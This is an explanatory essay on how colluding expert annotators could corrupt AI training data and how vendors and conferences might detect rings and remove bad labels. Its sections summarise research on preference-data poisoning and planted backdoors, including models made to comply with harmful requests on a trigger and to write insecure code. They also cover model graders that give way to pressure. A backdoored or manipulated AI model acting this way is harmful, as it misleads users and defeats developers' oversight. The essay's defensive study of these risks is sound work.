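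Preference data has been corrupted by accident. Wu recounts that a bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, distorted its ratings so badly that correcting them changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. The bug went unnoticed for months, until someone looked through the data by hand.

Showing annotators their own past choices may not expose tampering either. Wu had 50 people choose between AI responses and then explain their choices. Sometimes Wu showed them the response they had rejected as if they had picked it, and they missed 91 percent of these swaps. These were online participants reading unfamiliar text, so specialists might well do better. Still, a vendor could not rely on this check to catch a manager who altered labels after submission.

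### One annotator who exaggerates

The Bradley–Terry example gives every label the same weight. Some newer methods, meant for groups whose members want different things, first estimate each annotator's preferences and then combine the estimates. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines whether annotators could exploit these methods. It calls a training method strategyproof if no annotator can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others do.

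Two existing methods are not strategyproof. With one of them, Pessimistic Social Welfare, a single strategic annotator can provably make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case, even if every annotator supplies unlimited labels.

Simpler numbers can illustrate the proof, which uses two possible answers with three features. Answer A scores 9 for accuracy and 0 for the other two features. Answer B scores 0.1 for mentioning a certain product and 10 for neat formatting. Nine experts care only about accuracy, each with a weight of 1/9. The tenth cares only about the product, with a weight of 1, so none of the experts care about formatting.

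If everyone is honest, A is worth 9 × 1/9 × 9 = 9 to the group and B is worth 0.1, so the method chooses A. But if the tenth expert pretends to care only about formatting, with a weight of 1, B appears to be worth 10. The method chooses B, and the group gets 0.1 instead of 9.

The lie works because the method estimates how much people care from how consistently they choose. For the nine honest experts, the gap between A and B is 1, so by the Bradley–Terry formula they pick A only 73 percent of the time. The tenth picks B almost every time, so the method estimates a much stronger preference. The example requires honest experts with weak preferences and a feature that distinguishes the answers but that nobody cares about. Real responses have plenty of such features, though a ring would have to find one that worked.

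Simply pooling the labels would have defeated this lie, because about 66 percent of them would still favour A. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model trained on pooled labels has the same average effect as picking a random annotator for each question and following their choice. This holds if people's preferences are a weighted sum of known features and the training questions resemble those the model will later face. Someone who provides a tenth of the labels therefore gets a tenth of the influence, however strong they claim their preferences are.

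Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled training is strategyproof in the limit where annotators always choose the answer they prefer, however slightly, because they then cannot exaggerate their preferences. It stops being strategyproof when annotators are inconsistent on close calls, because someone who always picks one side has more influence than an honest colleague who picks it 60 percent of the time.

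I think strategyproofness is mostly the wrong guarantee against a ring of annotators. It removes the incentive to misreport one's preferences, but the preferences themselves may be the problem. Physicians who want a model to recommend their employer's drug can label accordingly and still count as honest under the theory. The definition also covers only one person changing their labels while everyone else's stay the same, whereas a ring changes several people's labels at once.

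Kleine Buening and colleagues propose replacing the sum with a median. Their method estimates each annotator's weights, takes the median weight for each feature, and allows for errors in the estimates by choosing the model with the best worst-case result. In the example, the median weight for formatting is zero, so the tenth expert's lie has no effect.

The remedy has a cost. With *d* features, *k* annotators and *n* comparisons from each, and leaving aside how well the comparisons cover the possible answers, an annotator's gain from lying is at most of the order √(*d*/*n*). The shortfall from the best possible model is at most of the order

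√(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*)

More comparisons per person shrink the second term but not the first, which is ten times as large for six annotators as for 600. The first term disappears if everyone wants the same thing, which is a fair assumption for many chemistry questions. But a chemist who labels 16 solutions provides very little data for estimating weights. The guarantee also assumes that a model can change each feature independently, but accuracy and length, for example, often rise together. A median offers no protection once half the annotators collude, which means three people in a pool of six.

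A fully strategyproof method, which leaves no incentive to lie, would do worse. Without extra assumptions, any such method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible total in the worst case. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem that, when an election has three or more possible outcomes, the only voting rule nobody can manipulate is one that lets a single voter decide.

Another approach is to keep annotators from learning the rule for combining their labels. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic once they understand that rule, but a ring that always favours one drug does not need to understand it. Annotators who stay through several rounds of training can also see how the model responds and adjust their labels. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) points out that most payment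 schemes for honest feedback do not account for this, because they assume a single round.

### How many bad examples it takes

Researchers measure these risks by deliberately corrupting training data, which is called data poisoning, and seeing what the model learns. Much of this work studies backdoors, where a model behaves normally until a particular phrase appears.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of their training text.

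The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later stage in which a developer trains a model on example conversations. Bad examples taught a model with 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of bad examples needed changed little when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

The number of bad examples needed to plant a backdoor did not grow with model size, at least up to 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors they planted early in training survive the safety training that developers do before release. In one set of experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoors.

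Theoretical work on preference labels seems to contradict this. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, derived bounds on how many invented preference pairs it takes to force a chosen behaviour on a model. According to Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, the number has to grow in proportion to the original dataset. Yang and colleagues add a lower limit for someone who can only flip existing labels. For a simplified model, exactly reaching the target behaviour requires

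flipped labels ≥ *g*/(2*β*)

where *g* measures how strongly the honest data pull the model away from the target, and *β* is a training setting that determines how much each label counts.

I think the two results are compatible because they differ in how much of the honest data opposes the change. Clean text almost never contains a trigger phrase, so adding more of it does little to undo a backdoor. But when a ring tries to change an ordinary answer, honest labels on the same question oppose it, and ten times as many of those labels make *g* roughly ten times as large. Expert annotation can resemble either case. A ring would need thousands of labels to change a model's answers about a common illness, but perhaps only a handful for a rare one that no honest annotator covered.

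### What ordinary feedback can change

Users who are not hired annotators can also influence a model this way. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who could only send prompts and vote on the responses. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 feedback examples, 200 of them malicious, and checked that its general ability stayed about the same.

After training on the user's votes, the model picked false claims about an invented animal in multiple-choice questions 65 percent of the time, up from 5 percent. For fake financial news, the figure rose from 34 to about 81 percent, and it was still 73 percent when 100 malicious examples were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. The model also wrote code with a particular security flaw in 60 percent of open-ended tasks.

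The effect was much weaker when the model had to state false facts in its own words. At the usual amounts of malicious feedback, it reverted to the answers it had learned before. Even when half of 10,000 examples were malicious, it gave the false answer only 16 percent of the time. The effect was also smaller with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a model on preference labels without a separate reward model. With DPO, the malicious feedback showed in 11 percent of multiple-choice answers and 5 percent of open-ended ones.

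Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new falsehood. This is a problem for expert annotation, because a ring that wants one treatment recommended before another, or one style of contract clause preferred, is trying to shift the model's preference between things it already knows.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) also found that a model can learn to prefer a kind of response without often producing it. After DPO training with 10 percent corrupted pairs, two models preferred the attacker's response in about 99 percent of those pairs, but on new prompts one produced the attacker's kind of response only 30 percent of the time, and the other 7 percent. The training still improved both models' scores on an ordinary benchmark, so a developer who judged the data by that score would have kept it.

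All of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and the researchers chose which data to corrupt. None of the experiments had annotators collude while a vendor checked their work. The percentages are therefore poor predictions of what a real ring would achieve. A more transferable finding is that the corrupted data often changed a model without lowering its general scores.

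Careless annotators do much less lasting harm than colluding ones. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) flipped 10 to 30 percent of the labels in a public dataset at random and gave less weight to labels that looked unreliable. The resulting model won slightly more than half of its comparisons against one trained by ordinary DPO on clean labels. Because random errors have no consistent pattern, a training method can learn the general pattern in the data and discount the exceptions. A ring's labels do have a consistent pattern, which may be the main one in a small speciality.

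Defences against deliberately flipped labels limit how much any single label can change the model. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes removing or reducing the weight of the labels whose reversal would change the model most. Removal helps most when the attacker has concentrated on such labels, while reducing their weight keeps more of the honest data. A third option, limiting how far training can move the model, reduces the attack's effect but biases the result even when nobody has cheated. I would be cautious about using any of these in a small field, because the only honest label on a rare disease may also change the model a lot.

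### Written answers, rubrics and benchmark keys

Annotators who write model answers have more control than those who choose between two responses, because they supply the words the model learns to imitate. Souly and colleagues, whose fine-tuning experiments are closest to this case, note that developers often get such data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate.

Later training may not remove what a model has learned from bad answers. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) trained models on corrupted examples of step-by-step reasoning, then trained one of them, with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 examples of correct and incorrect mathematical reasoning. The attack became weaker but still succeeded more than half the time, and the model also got worse at its legitimate tasks.

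A rubric can have a wider effect than either a label or an answer. A preference label records one judgement, but a developer may use one rubric to score thousands of responses as a model practises the same task. In a rubric with 20 checkpoints worth 5 points each, a response that meets 12 earns 60 points and one that meets 11 earns 55. If the rubric's author raises two checkpoints that only the second response meets from 5 points to 8, the second response wins by 61 to 60, even though every checkpoint is still accurate. A developer that later withdraws the rubric also has to deal with every response scored with it.

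An automatic judge tuned on expert labels similarly extends their influence to many more assessments. The AI panel of Ren and colleagues, for example, assessed almost 20 solutions for every expert label used to tune it.

A ring that writes benchmark questions can mislead people as well as models. Suppose one model answers 120 of 200 questions correctly and another answers 116. The ring wrote five of the questions, which the first model got right and the second got wrong, and it set each answer key to match the second model's mistake. The published scores will be 115 and 121. Buyers may then choose the worse model, and a developer that uses the benchmark to decide between two training runs may keep the wrong one. Only 2.5 percent of the keys are false, far below the share of doubtful answers that auditors estimated in the biology and chemistry questions of Humanity's Last Exam.

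False answer keys are easier to correct than false labels, though, if the benchmark is public. When several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the organisers can have an outside specialist check that question first. This works less well for a private benchmark, and not at all if the models learned the same error from the same experts.

### What can outweigh a ring

More data helps only if it bears on the same question. A million extra labels on cookery will not correct a false preference in spectroscopy. A developer that wants to dilute a ring's labels should buy a small number from annotators outside the pool, on the subjects where it has the fewest. This is also cheaper than enlarging the whole dataset.

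AI graders can give a second opinion from outside the pool, and they have no personal ties to the annotators. They are independent only if nobody trained them on the ring's labels. The panel used by Ren and colleagues disagreed with the chemists too often to overrule an expert, but such disagreements can suggest which labels a human should recheck. Graders can also make the same mistakes. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proposes scoring AI answers by peer prediction, and shows that models gain nothing by deceiving if the pool of models is large and diverse. A few graders derived from the same model don't meet that condition.

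People can sometimes talk a model grader out of a correct judgement. Wu tested 15 models by asking each to choose the better of two responses. When he calmly told them that they had chosen the other one, nine almost never went along with it. But under explicit pressure to change their choice, the median model gave way 91 percent of the time. Stronger models have appeared since and may resist better. A developer can avoid the problem by giving the grader the work without any comments from the annotator or checker.

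If a computer can check a model's answers, the developer may not need preference labels. In one common form of training, a model produces several answers to each question, a fixed rule scores them, and training favours the higher-scoring ones. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this as "essentially robust to preference data poisoning by construction", because no outside preference labels enter the training. Similarly, a proof checker accepts or rejects each step of a proof by fixed rules, so mathematicians cannot get a false step accepted by agreeing that it is true.

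This still requires trusting whoever writes the question and the rule. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to make sure that the statement means the same as the original problem. If the rule compares a number with a reference answer, a ring that wrote the reference answer controls the score. Program tests cover only what their author thought to test. The insecure code in Hillel and colleagues' experiment did what it was meant to do, so it would have passed an ordinary functional test. But there are far fewer statements, tests and reference answers than scored responses, so a developer can have outside specialists check them more thoroughly.

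For everything else, the best check is to compare the trained model with the judgements of experts who had no part in producing its training data. Twenty judgements can be enough to test one narrow question. If outside experts favour one kind of answer 70 percent of the time and a ring has taught the model to favour the other, the model should agree with them on about six of 20 new cases instead of 14. The chance that it agrees on ten or more, and so looks acceptable, is about 5 percent. But the developer has to test the question the ring targeted. Covering 100 such questions takes 2,000 judgements, so it makes sense to begin with those where someone stands to gain from a particular answer.

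Formal mathematics and much of programming have good automatic checks. Physics and chemistry have them for calculations, but not for whether a method was sound, as the disputed shortcuts showed. An experiment can settle some questions in biology and chemistry, but it may take months and cost more than all the labels. Law, finance and clinical medicine have the fewest automatic checks. A computer can confirm that a cited case exists or that a dose is within the approved range, but it can't determine which of two contracts protects a client better or which of two reasonable treatments a patient should try first.

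## Finding a ring in the data

A ring may be easier to find than its false labels when a computer can't check the answers. Members have to get hold of one another's work, judge it and benefit from the result. Each step can leave a record, even though their private agreement usually leaves none that a vendor or conference can see.

### What an investigator can see

| Clue | At a conference | At an annotation vendor |
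|---|---|---|
| Choice of work | Bids | Tasks opened, claimed or skipped |
| Judgements | Review scores | Approvals, ratings and labels |
| Text | Written reviews | Drafts, answers and any comments |
| Timing | When a review arrives | Time spent on each task |
| Identity | Accounts, email addresses, past papers | Accounts, identity documents, devices |
| Money | Usually none | Pay, bonuses and bank details |

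Bids are a natural place to start because they strongly influence who reviews what. *A Dataset on Malicious Paper Bidding in Peer Review* (2022) reports that reviewers had bid for the paper in 77.4 percent of assignments at AAAI 2021. If a vendor's checkers pick tasks from a queue, the tasks they open, claim and skip provide a similar record. If software assigns tasks at random, an investigator has to rely on the other clues.

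### Searching the bids

*On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (Jecmen, Shah and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an algorithm could find a ring using only the bids and the list of who wrote which paper. The researchers had no bids from a known ring, so they added invented rings to two datasets they assumed had none. One held real bids by 596 reviewers on 526 papers at AAMAS 2021, an AI conference. It did not include the authors' names, so the researchers guessed them from declared conflicts of interest. The other dataset, S2ORC, combined 2,446 real papers and their authors with artificial bids from 2,483 reviewers.

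For each ring, they picked *k* reviewers at random from those who had also written papers, and added bids between them until the group reached a chosen density:

density = links within the group ÷ *k*(*k* − 1)

A link from one reviewer to another means that the first reviewer bid on at least one of the second's papers. Ten people have 90 possible links, so a density of 1 means that all 90 exist.

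Honest reviewers form dense groups too. The AAMAS data contained 1,113 pairs of reviewers who had bid on each other's papers. The largest groups in which everyone had bid on everyone else's papers had six members, and there were 13 of them. In S2ORC, such groups had up to nine members. A ring no larger than these cannot be distinguished from honest groups by its size and density.

A larger ring should stand out, but the algorithm isn't given the ring's size, so it has to compare small, dense groups with larger, looser ones. One method scores a group by counting its links and subtracting the number expected if each possible link existed with a probability of one-third. A ring of 10 in which every member is linked to every other scores 90 − 30 = 60. But 30 honest specialists with half of their 870 possible links would score 435 − 290 = 145, so the algorithm would pick them instead.

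Jecmen and colleagues tried several such methods, including one designed to catch fake product reviews and another, TellTail, that had found fake followers on Twitter. They measured success by overlap, the number of people in both the flagged group and the true ring divided by the number in either. If an algorithm flags ten people and five of them belong to a ring of ten, the overlap is 5/15, or 33 percent. When ten colluders bid on all of one another's papers, the best method on the AAMAS data achieved an average overlap of 31 percent, but the same method found almost nothing on S2ORC.

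A few more members could make a ring much easier to detect. In the AAMAS data, TellTail's overlap with the ring averaged 3 percent for a complete ring of 12 and 85 percent for a complete ring of 14. But if the 14 members left out a fifth of their links, the overlap fell to 2 percent. A ring could still benefit after leaving out links. Rings that escaped every algorithm got a fellow member assigned to up to 30 percent of their papers in the AAMAS data and 24 percent in S2ORC. Up to 54 percent of their members in the AAMAS data and 35 percent in S2ORC had at least one paper assigned to another colluder.

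These algorithms did not use reviewers' expertise, which might have exposed some of the invented rings, since a random group will often bid on papers outside its members' fields. *CABAL* tested a more realistic ring, whose members bid only on papers that suited them. An AI model played the 140 reviewers in its simulated conference, 18 of whom were colluding. One algorithm flagged 89 reviewers, including 16 of the 18 colluders. Colluders made up 18 percent of those flagged and 13 percent of all reviewers, so the algorithm did little better than chance. When TellTail used only the strongest bids, it flagged about four reviewers, three of them colluders, and missed the other 15 colluders.

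Bids would be even less informative in a small pool. If six chemists check one another's work at random, every pair will soon have links in both directions, and the density will be 1 whether or not anyone is colluding. An investigator then has to look at the judgements. Judgements may also reveal more than bids at conferences. The colluders in *CABAL* scored their partners' papers about two points higher, on a ten-point scale, than honest reviewers of the same papers.

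### Removing a group's reviews

Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review*, propose a test that uses scores instead of bids. They took the idea from a type of auction that charges each bidder for the difference their presence makes to everyone else. Their test asks what difference a suspected group's reviews make to its own members' papers:

1. Rank the papers by average score and accept as many as the conference has room for.
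2. Delete every review written by the suspected group, recalculate the averages and accept the same number again.
3. Count the members' accepted papers both times, and divide the difference by the number of places.
4. Repeat the calculation for 200 groups of the same size, drawn at random from all reviewers.
5. Calculate *p* = (1 + the number of random groups with a difference at least as large) ÷ 201.

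The test flags the group if *p* is below 0.01, which allows at most one of the 200 random groups to match it. Suppose a conference accepts 859 papers, 12 of them by members of the suspected group. If only seven of those 12 get in without the group's reviews, the difference is five papers, or 0.58 percent of the places. The difference will be close to zero for most random groups, because their members rarely review one another.

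A companion test measures how much the scores of everyone else's papers rise when the group's reviews are removed, since colluders may mark down their competitors. Another measures how much reviewers disagree about the members' own papers.

Rabinovitz and colleagues tried the tests on data from ICLR 2021, which had 2,594 submissions and 10,022 reviews. The conference had not revealed who reviewed which paper, so they assigned the reviews to reviewers at random, then altered the scores given by invented rings. Colluders were 2.5 times as likely to get a fellow member's paper as they would have been by chance. The test for marking down competitors detected nearly every ring of about 20 that used this tactic, while the test based on members' acceptances needed about 50 colluders. The disagreement test needed at least 80 and detected only blatant manipulation. Together, the three tests detected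 rings of about 20 almost every time.

The result for rings of 20 is probably due largely to their hostility toward outsiders. At those rates, 20 colluders write about 77 reviews, and only one or two are of a fellow member's paper. Most of the evidence is in the unfairly low scores they give other people's papers. Annotators who only approve one another's work would leave no such evidence.

The tests flagged fewer than 1 percent of innocent groups. But these were random groups in a dataset with randomly assigned reviews, so their members had no shared tastes. Real specialists review one another often and may honestly like the same kind of work. Removing their reviews could hurt their papers much more than removing a random group's would, and the test could wrongly flag this as collusion. A fairer comparison would use groups from equally narrow specialities.

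The organisers also need a group to test, and 6,385 reviewers can form far too many groups to test them all. Rabinovitz and colleagues therefore sorted reviewers into 79 clusters by research interests and institution. For each test, their program started from the 10 most suspicious clusters and added or removed one person at a time, as long as each change made the group look more suspicious. It then combined the most suspicious group from each test in different ways.

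Flagging everyone who appeared in any of the three groups caught about 80 percent of the colluders, but only about 55 percent of the people flagged were guilty. Flagging only people who appeared in at least two groups raised the guilty share above 90 percent for the larger rings, but caught only about a fifth of the colluders. The broader method flagged about 150 people even when the ring was small, so with a ring of 30, at least four-fifths of the people flagged were innocent.

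All the collusion was artificial, and the program looked for rings using the same research interests and institutions that the researchers had used to build them. The method also needs an honest majority, because a ring that supplies most of the scores determines what looks normal. The disagreement test failed entirely on a smaller dataset with 136 reviewers, because colluders soon supplied most of the reviews of their own papers and left hardly any honest scores to disagree with.

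A vendor could run a similar test by removing a suspected group's approvals and counting how many of its members' tasks would still pass. This works only if tasks have more than one checker, since otherwise no approvals are left to count. It also needs a larger pool than many specialities have. Six chemists form only 15 pairs, so even if the guilty pair looks worse than all the others, the lowest possible *p* is 1/15, or about 7 percent. To reach 1 percent for a pair, the pool must have at least 15 people.

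### Shared mistakes

Examiners have a similar problem with students who copy. Two good students will give many of the same answers because those answers are right, so shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying. *Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing* (KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen, 2014) suggests that several measures used to catch cheating in multiple-choice exams could be adapted for paid online workers.

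Suppose two experts are each right on 80 percent of questions with five possible answers, and their mistakes are spread evenly over the four wrong ones. If they work independently, they give the same wrong answer on

0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 4 = 1 percent

of the questions. On 100 questions, five or more identical mistakes would happen by chance only about once in 300 times. But if one wrong answer is so tempting that everyone who makes a mistake chooses it, the rate rises to 4 percent, and five or more identical mistakes will happen 37 percent of the time. An investigator therefore has to know how popular each wrong answer is among other people. Four other chemists are too few to tell.

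A decision to approve or reject has only one wrong answer, so two annotators who both get a task wrong always make the same mistake. The test also requires the right answers, which a vendor may have for only a few gold questions. On 10 gold questions, a pair who copied every answer would share two mistakes on average, but an honest pair would share two or more about 6 percent of the time. An honest pool of six annotators has 15 pairs, so on average nearly one pair would share at least two mistakes.

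Copying leaves a pattern even in ratings, which have no right answer. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues obtained product ratings from an online retailer, in which 123 people had scored 20 items from 1 to 10. Thirty-six of them later admitted colluding, in about six groups of two to 11 people. Typically one member rated the items, and the others copied the scores with small changes. The admissions make this unusually good evidence that paid raters collude, although some of the people who admitted nothing may also have colluded.

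Their method subtracts each item's average score, so that two people don't look suspicious merely for liking a popular product. It then compares the remaining differences using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two people depart from the average in exactly the same pattern and around 0 when their patterns are unrelated. If one person's differences on four items are +3, −2, +1 and −2, and another's are +2, −2, +1 and −1, the similarity is

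(6 + 4 + 1 + 2) ÷ √(18 × 10) = 0.97

The method flags any pair above 0.85. The researchers acknowledge that it can flag two people with very similar tastes, and that it suits questions of opinion better than questions with a correct answer, on which two good workers will naturally agree.

Song, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks*, try to allow for ability. They estimate each person's accuracy together with the probability *H* that a pair colludes on any given task. Colluders always give the same label, so the pair should agree with probability

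*H* + (1 − *H*)*A*

where *A* is how often they would agree if they worked independently. Two experts who are right on 80 percent of yes-or-no questions should agree on 68 percent. If they actually agree on 84 percent, the best estimate of *H* is 0.5, meaning that they collude on half their tasks. For two experts who never make a mistake, *A* is 1 and the formula gives the same result for every value of *H*, so their labels cannot show whether they collude.

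The method needs many shared tasks. In simulations with ten workers, Song and colleagues generally identified the colluding pairs more reliably as the number of tasks rose from 25 to 1,000, as long as their model let workers differ in accuracy. Two chemists who share only 16 tasks and collude on half of them will agree on about 13, but an honest pair with 16 shared tasks will also agree on 13 or more about one time in five.

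The simulations also showed why colluders benefit from doing some honest work. A method that assumed all workers were independent still performed well when three of them gave the wrong answer to every task, because it learned to treat their answers as reliably wrong. It could no longer correct for their answers when they colluded on only half the tasks.

### Agreement without collusion

All these tests are designed to find judgements that are more alike than people's separate abilities would explain. Collusion is one possible cause and shared training is another. Adjusting for each person's overall accuracy does not remove the effect of shared training, because two people with the same teacher tend to make mistakes on the same tasks.

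Guidelines have the same effect on a whole project. If they tell checkers to reject any proof that relies on a computer search, every checker will reject such a proof even when it is sound, and their agreement is not evidence of collusion. A vendor can test this explanation if it records which version of the guidelines each person was using. If the agreement began when the wording changed, and includes everyone who saw the change, the wording probably caused it.

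Annotators who use the same chatbot can make the same unusual mistakes, such as citing the same invented reference. To check for this, an investigator can give the disputed tasks to several common AI models and see whether the same errors appear. A match doesn't rule out collusion, because a ring can use a chatbot too.

A more informative test is whether a checker's judgement depends on whose work it is. A vendor could have someone reword a sample of one annotator's submissions and remove anything that might identify the author, then send them to the suspected partner along with other people's work. A checker who honestly shares the author's views should approve the reworded versions about as often as the originals. If the approval rate falls sharply, the checker was probably recognising the author. Another specialist has to confirm that the rewording hasn't changed the quality of the work,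 which makes this test too expensive for routine use.

### How many of the people flagged are innocent

Even an accurate test can accuse more innocent people than guilty ones when collusion is rare. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 experts, 10 of whom collude. A test catches 90 percent of colluders and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest people. It will flag

10 × 0.9 = 9 colluders

990 × 0.01 = 9.9, or about 10, honest experts

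Someone on the list of 19 is therefore slightly more likely to be honest than not, even though the test is right about 99 percent of honest people. If there were 100 colluders, the same test would flag 90 of them and nine honest experts, so 91 percent of accusations would be right. Nobody knows how common collusion is in expert annotation, so a vendor can't calculate what share of the people it flags are colluders.

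Testing pairs makes the problem worse. A thousand experts form 499,500 pairs, and a 1 percent error rate would produce almost 5,000 false alarms. Stricter thresholds reduce this number but also miss more rings, as they did in the conference experiments.

A second test helps if it has different weaknesses from the first. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are unrelated, about eight of the nine colluders will fail both, and probably no honest experts will. But if the first test flagged two honest people because they trained together, a second test based on agreement will probably flag them again. Payment records, or a check of who claimed whose tasks, would be a better second test.

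Jecmen and colleagues warn that a false accusation can have enormous consequences for a reviewer's career, and say that organisers should investigate thoroughly by hand before acting. A sensible vendor would respond to a flag with a step that does little harm if the person is innocent, such as sending their recent work to an outside specialist or no longer letting two people check each other's work. The vendor can do either without telling anyone that they are under suspicion.

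### What tips add

In most known cases, a person raised the alarm: an author at the *Journal of Vibration and Control*, a reader at Frontiers, an editor at PLOS ONE and a new hire at Mercor. The algorithm CIDRE flagged a group of surgery journals, but Clarivate acted years later, and only after journalists reported on them.

This record probably understates how useful data is for finding rings, because few outsiders have had access to it. The record also leaves out every ring that nobody reported. Still, people can supply evidence that no test of agreement can, such as a message in which someone offers a favourable review.

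AAAI (2026) relied on such evidence when members of its community reported off-platform discussions about coordinating bids for its 2027 conference. In its letter, AAAI acknowledged that two people can end up reviewing each other's papers without any deal. In its main assignment rounds, it therefore banned such pairings when both people had bid on each other's papers, but otherwise only penalised them heavily. It also promised to audit the scores from any remaining reciprocal pairings, and asked people to send further reports, with specific evidence, to its ethics channel.

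A tip also makes statistical tests more useful by narrowing the search. Suppose a credible report names five people, two of whom are colluding. On average, the test from the previous example would catch 1.8 of the two colluders and wrongly flag 0.03 of the three honest people. The test is as accurate as before, but it is applied to far fewer honest people.

Tips can be malicious. A ring has a reason to accuse an honest checker who keeps rejecting its work, and several members can back up the accusation. A vendor should treat a tip as a reason to examine the records, and count tips from people who work closely together as one source until it finds independent evidence to support them.

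### What a vendor would have to log

For these tests, a vendor would need to record more than its final labels. The records should show who assigned, checked, overrode and paid for each task, as well as who was eligible to check it and who opened or skipped it. Without the list of eligible people, an investigator can't calculate how often two friends would check each other's work by chance. The vendor should also keep the judgements experts made before any discussion, because experts who settle a disagreement openly will end up with identical labels.

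Timestamps can also help to clear people as well as incriminate them. In November 2025, a software bug at the conference platform OpenReview gave people unauthorised access to information about authors and reviewers. Staff analysed the server logs, and ACL Rolling Review's *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) reports that the effect on ARR's reviews was very minor, because nearly all of them were final before the leak. A vendor that discovers a leaked answer key could likewise use its logs to separate work submitted before the leak from work submitted after it.

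Records of past contact would also help. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey, describes a method that estimates the probability of collusion from workers' past collaborations on the same tasks. A vendor could combine this method with the ties it checks before assigning work. It could delete device data sooner than task records, because device data reveals more about people's private lives.

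An approval rate is a poor substitute for these records. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on Reddit, hired online workers who had completed at least 1,000 tasks with an approval rate of at least 98 percent. Several of the most prolific workers still labelled posts without reading them. The researchers noticed because most of the posts took neither side on Brexit, while these workers' labels were random or followed a fixed pattern. They attribute the high approval rates to employers who hesitate to reject bad work because they fear reprisals on sites where workers review employers.

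### Who should be able to complain

Fear of reprisal can silence annotators even more easily, since they depend on the vendor for work and on their colleagues for approval. Complaints should therefore bypass the project's manager, who may be involved. The vendor could let annotators, checkers and its own staff report to someone outside the project, or to the developer in case the vendor prefers to keep the matter quiet. Confidentiality agreements would have to permit such reports explicitly. Otherwise, a physicist who sends the developer two suspicious solutions could be breaching their contract.

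The reporting channel should let investigators ask anonymous sources follow-up questions, because a first report will often be too vague to act on. It should also accept complaints from people the vendor has suspended. They have a grievance, but they may know how the ring recruited its members, and they no longer risk losing their work. For a public benchmark, anyone who finds a wrong answer should be able to report it without knowing who wrote the question, and to see what the organisers decided.

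Anonymity gives someone who complains little protection in a pool of six. If a vendor questions two spectroscopists the day after a complaint, those two can probably guess that the third one made it. The vendor could instead send a sample of everyone's work to outside specialists at irregular intervals, even when nobody has complained, so that an audit that follows a tip looks like any other.

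## After discovery: retractions, exclusion and removing bad labels

A publisher that uncovers a review ring has to deal with its members and with every paper they helped get published. It can bar the members from submitting or reviewing, as ACM did after its conference inquiry, and inform their employers. Its main remedy for the papers is retraction, a public notice that readers should no longer rely on an article, which normally stays online with a warning attached. A vendor that uncovers a ring of annotators similarly has to decide what to do about the annotators and their labels, which customers may already have used to train models.

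### Judging papers in batches

Most large publishers belong to the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) and commit to following its guidance. COPE's *Addressing concerns about systematic manipulation of the publication process* (2023) lets a journal assess linked papers as one batch. Investigators examine a few papers closely, use the signs they find to identify others, and apply the same standard to all of them. They write to each group of authors separately, after checking that the email addresses belong to the authors and not to a paper mill. They also compare the replies, because an explanation that sounds reasonable for one paper is less convincing when a dozen groups of authors send it in the same words.

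COPE requires less evidence to retract a paper than to blame a person. A suspicious pattern can be enough for a retraction, without direct proof of who arranged it, but the notice shouldn't imply that any individual is guilty unless an institution's inquiry supports this. Vendors should make the same distinction. They can stop using doubtful labels on evidence that would not justify ending anyone's contract.

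COPE revised its retraction guidelines in 2025, mainly because of paper mills and other systematic problems with peer review. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, fake reviewers, paper mill use, citation manipulation and unverifiable authorship are now explicit grounds for retraction. In a mass retraction, each notice should identify the article as part of a group affected by the same manipulation. Mass retractions can include work by innocent authors, so COPE recommends offering them a fresh review before the notice appears.

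Journals should retract as soon as they are convinced that a paper is unreliable, even if the authors' university has not finished its own inquiry. A journal that needs several months to decide should publish an expression of concern to warn readers in the meantime. Andrew Grey of the University of Auckland, whose complaints have led to many retractions, called the timing too vague and wanted notices within a few weeks of a decision. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, said cases vary too widely for a fixed deadline.

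### How long bad papers stay in circulation

*How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) analysed 46,087 retractions. The median time from publication to retraction was 41 days at the engineering society IEEE, about a year and a half at Elsevier, 2.6 years at Wiley and 4.3 years at PLOS. These figures leave out papers that publishers have not yet retracted, so the real delays are longer.

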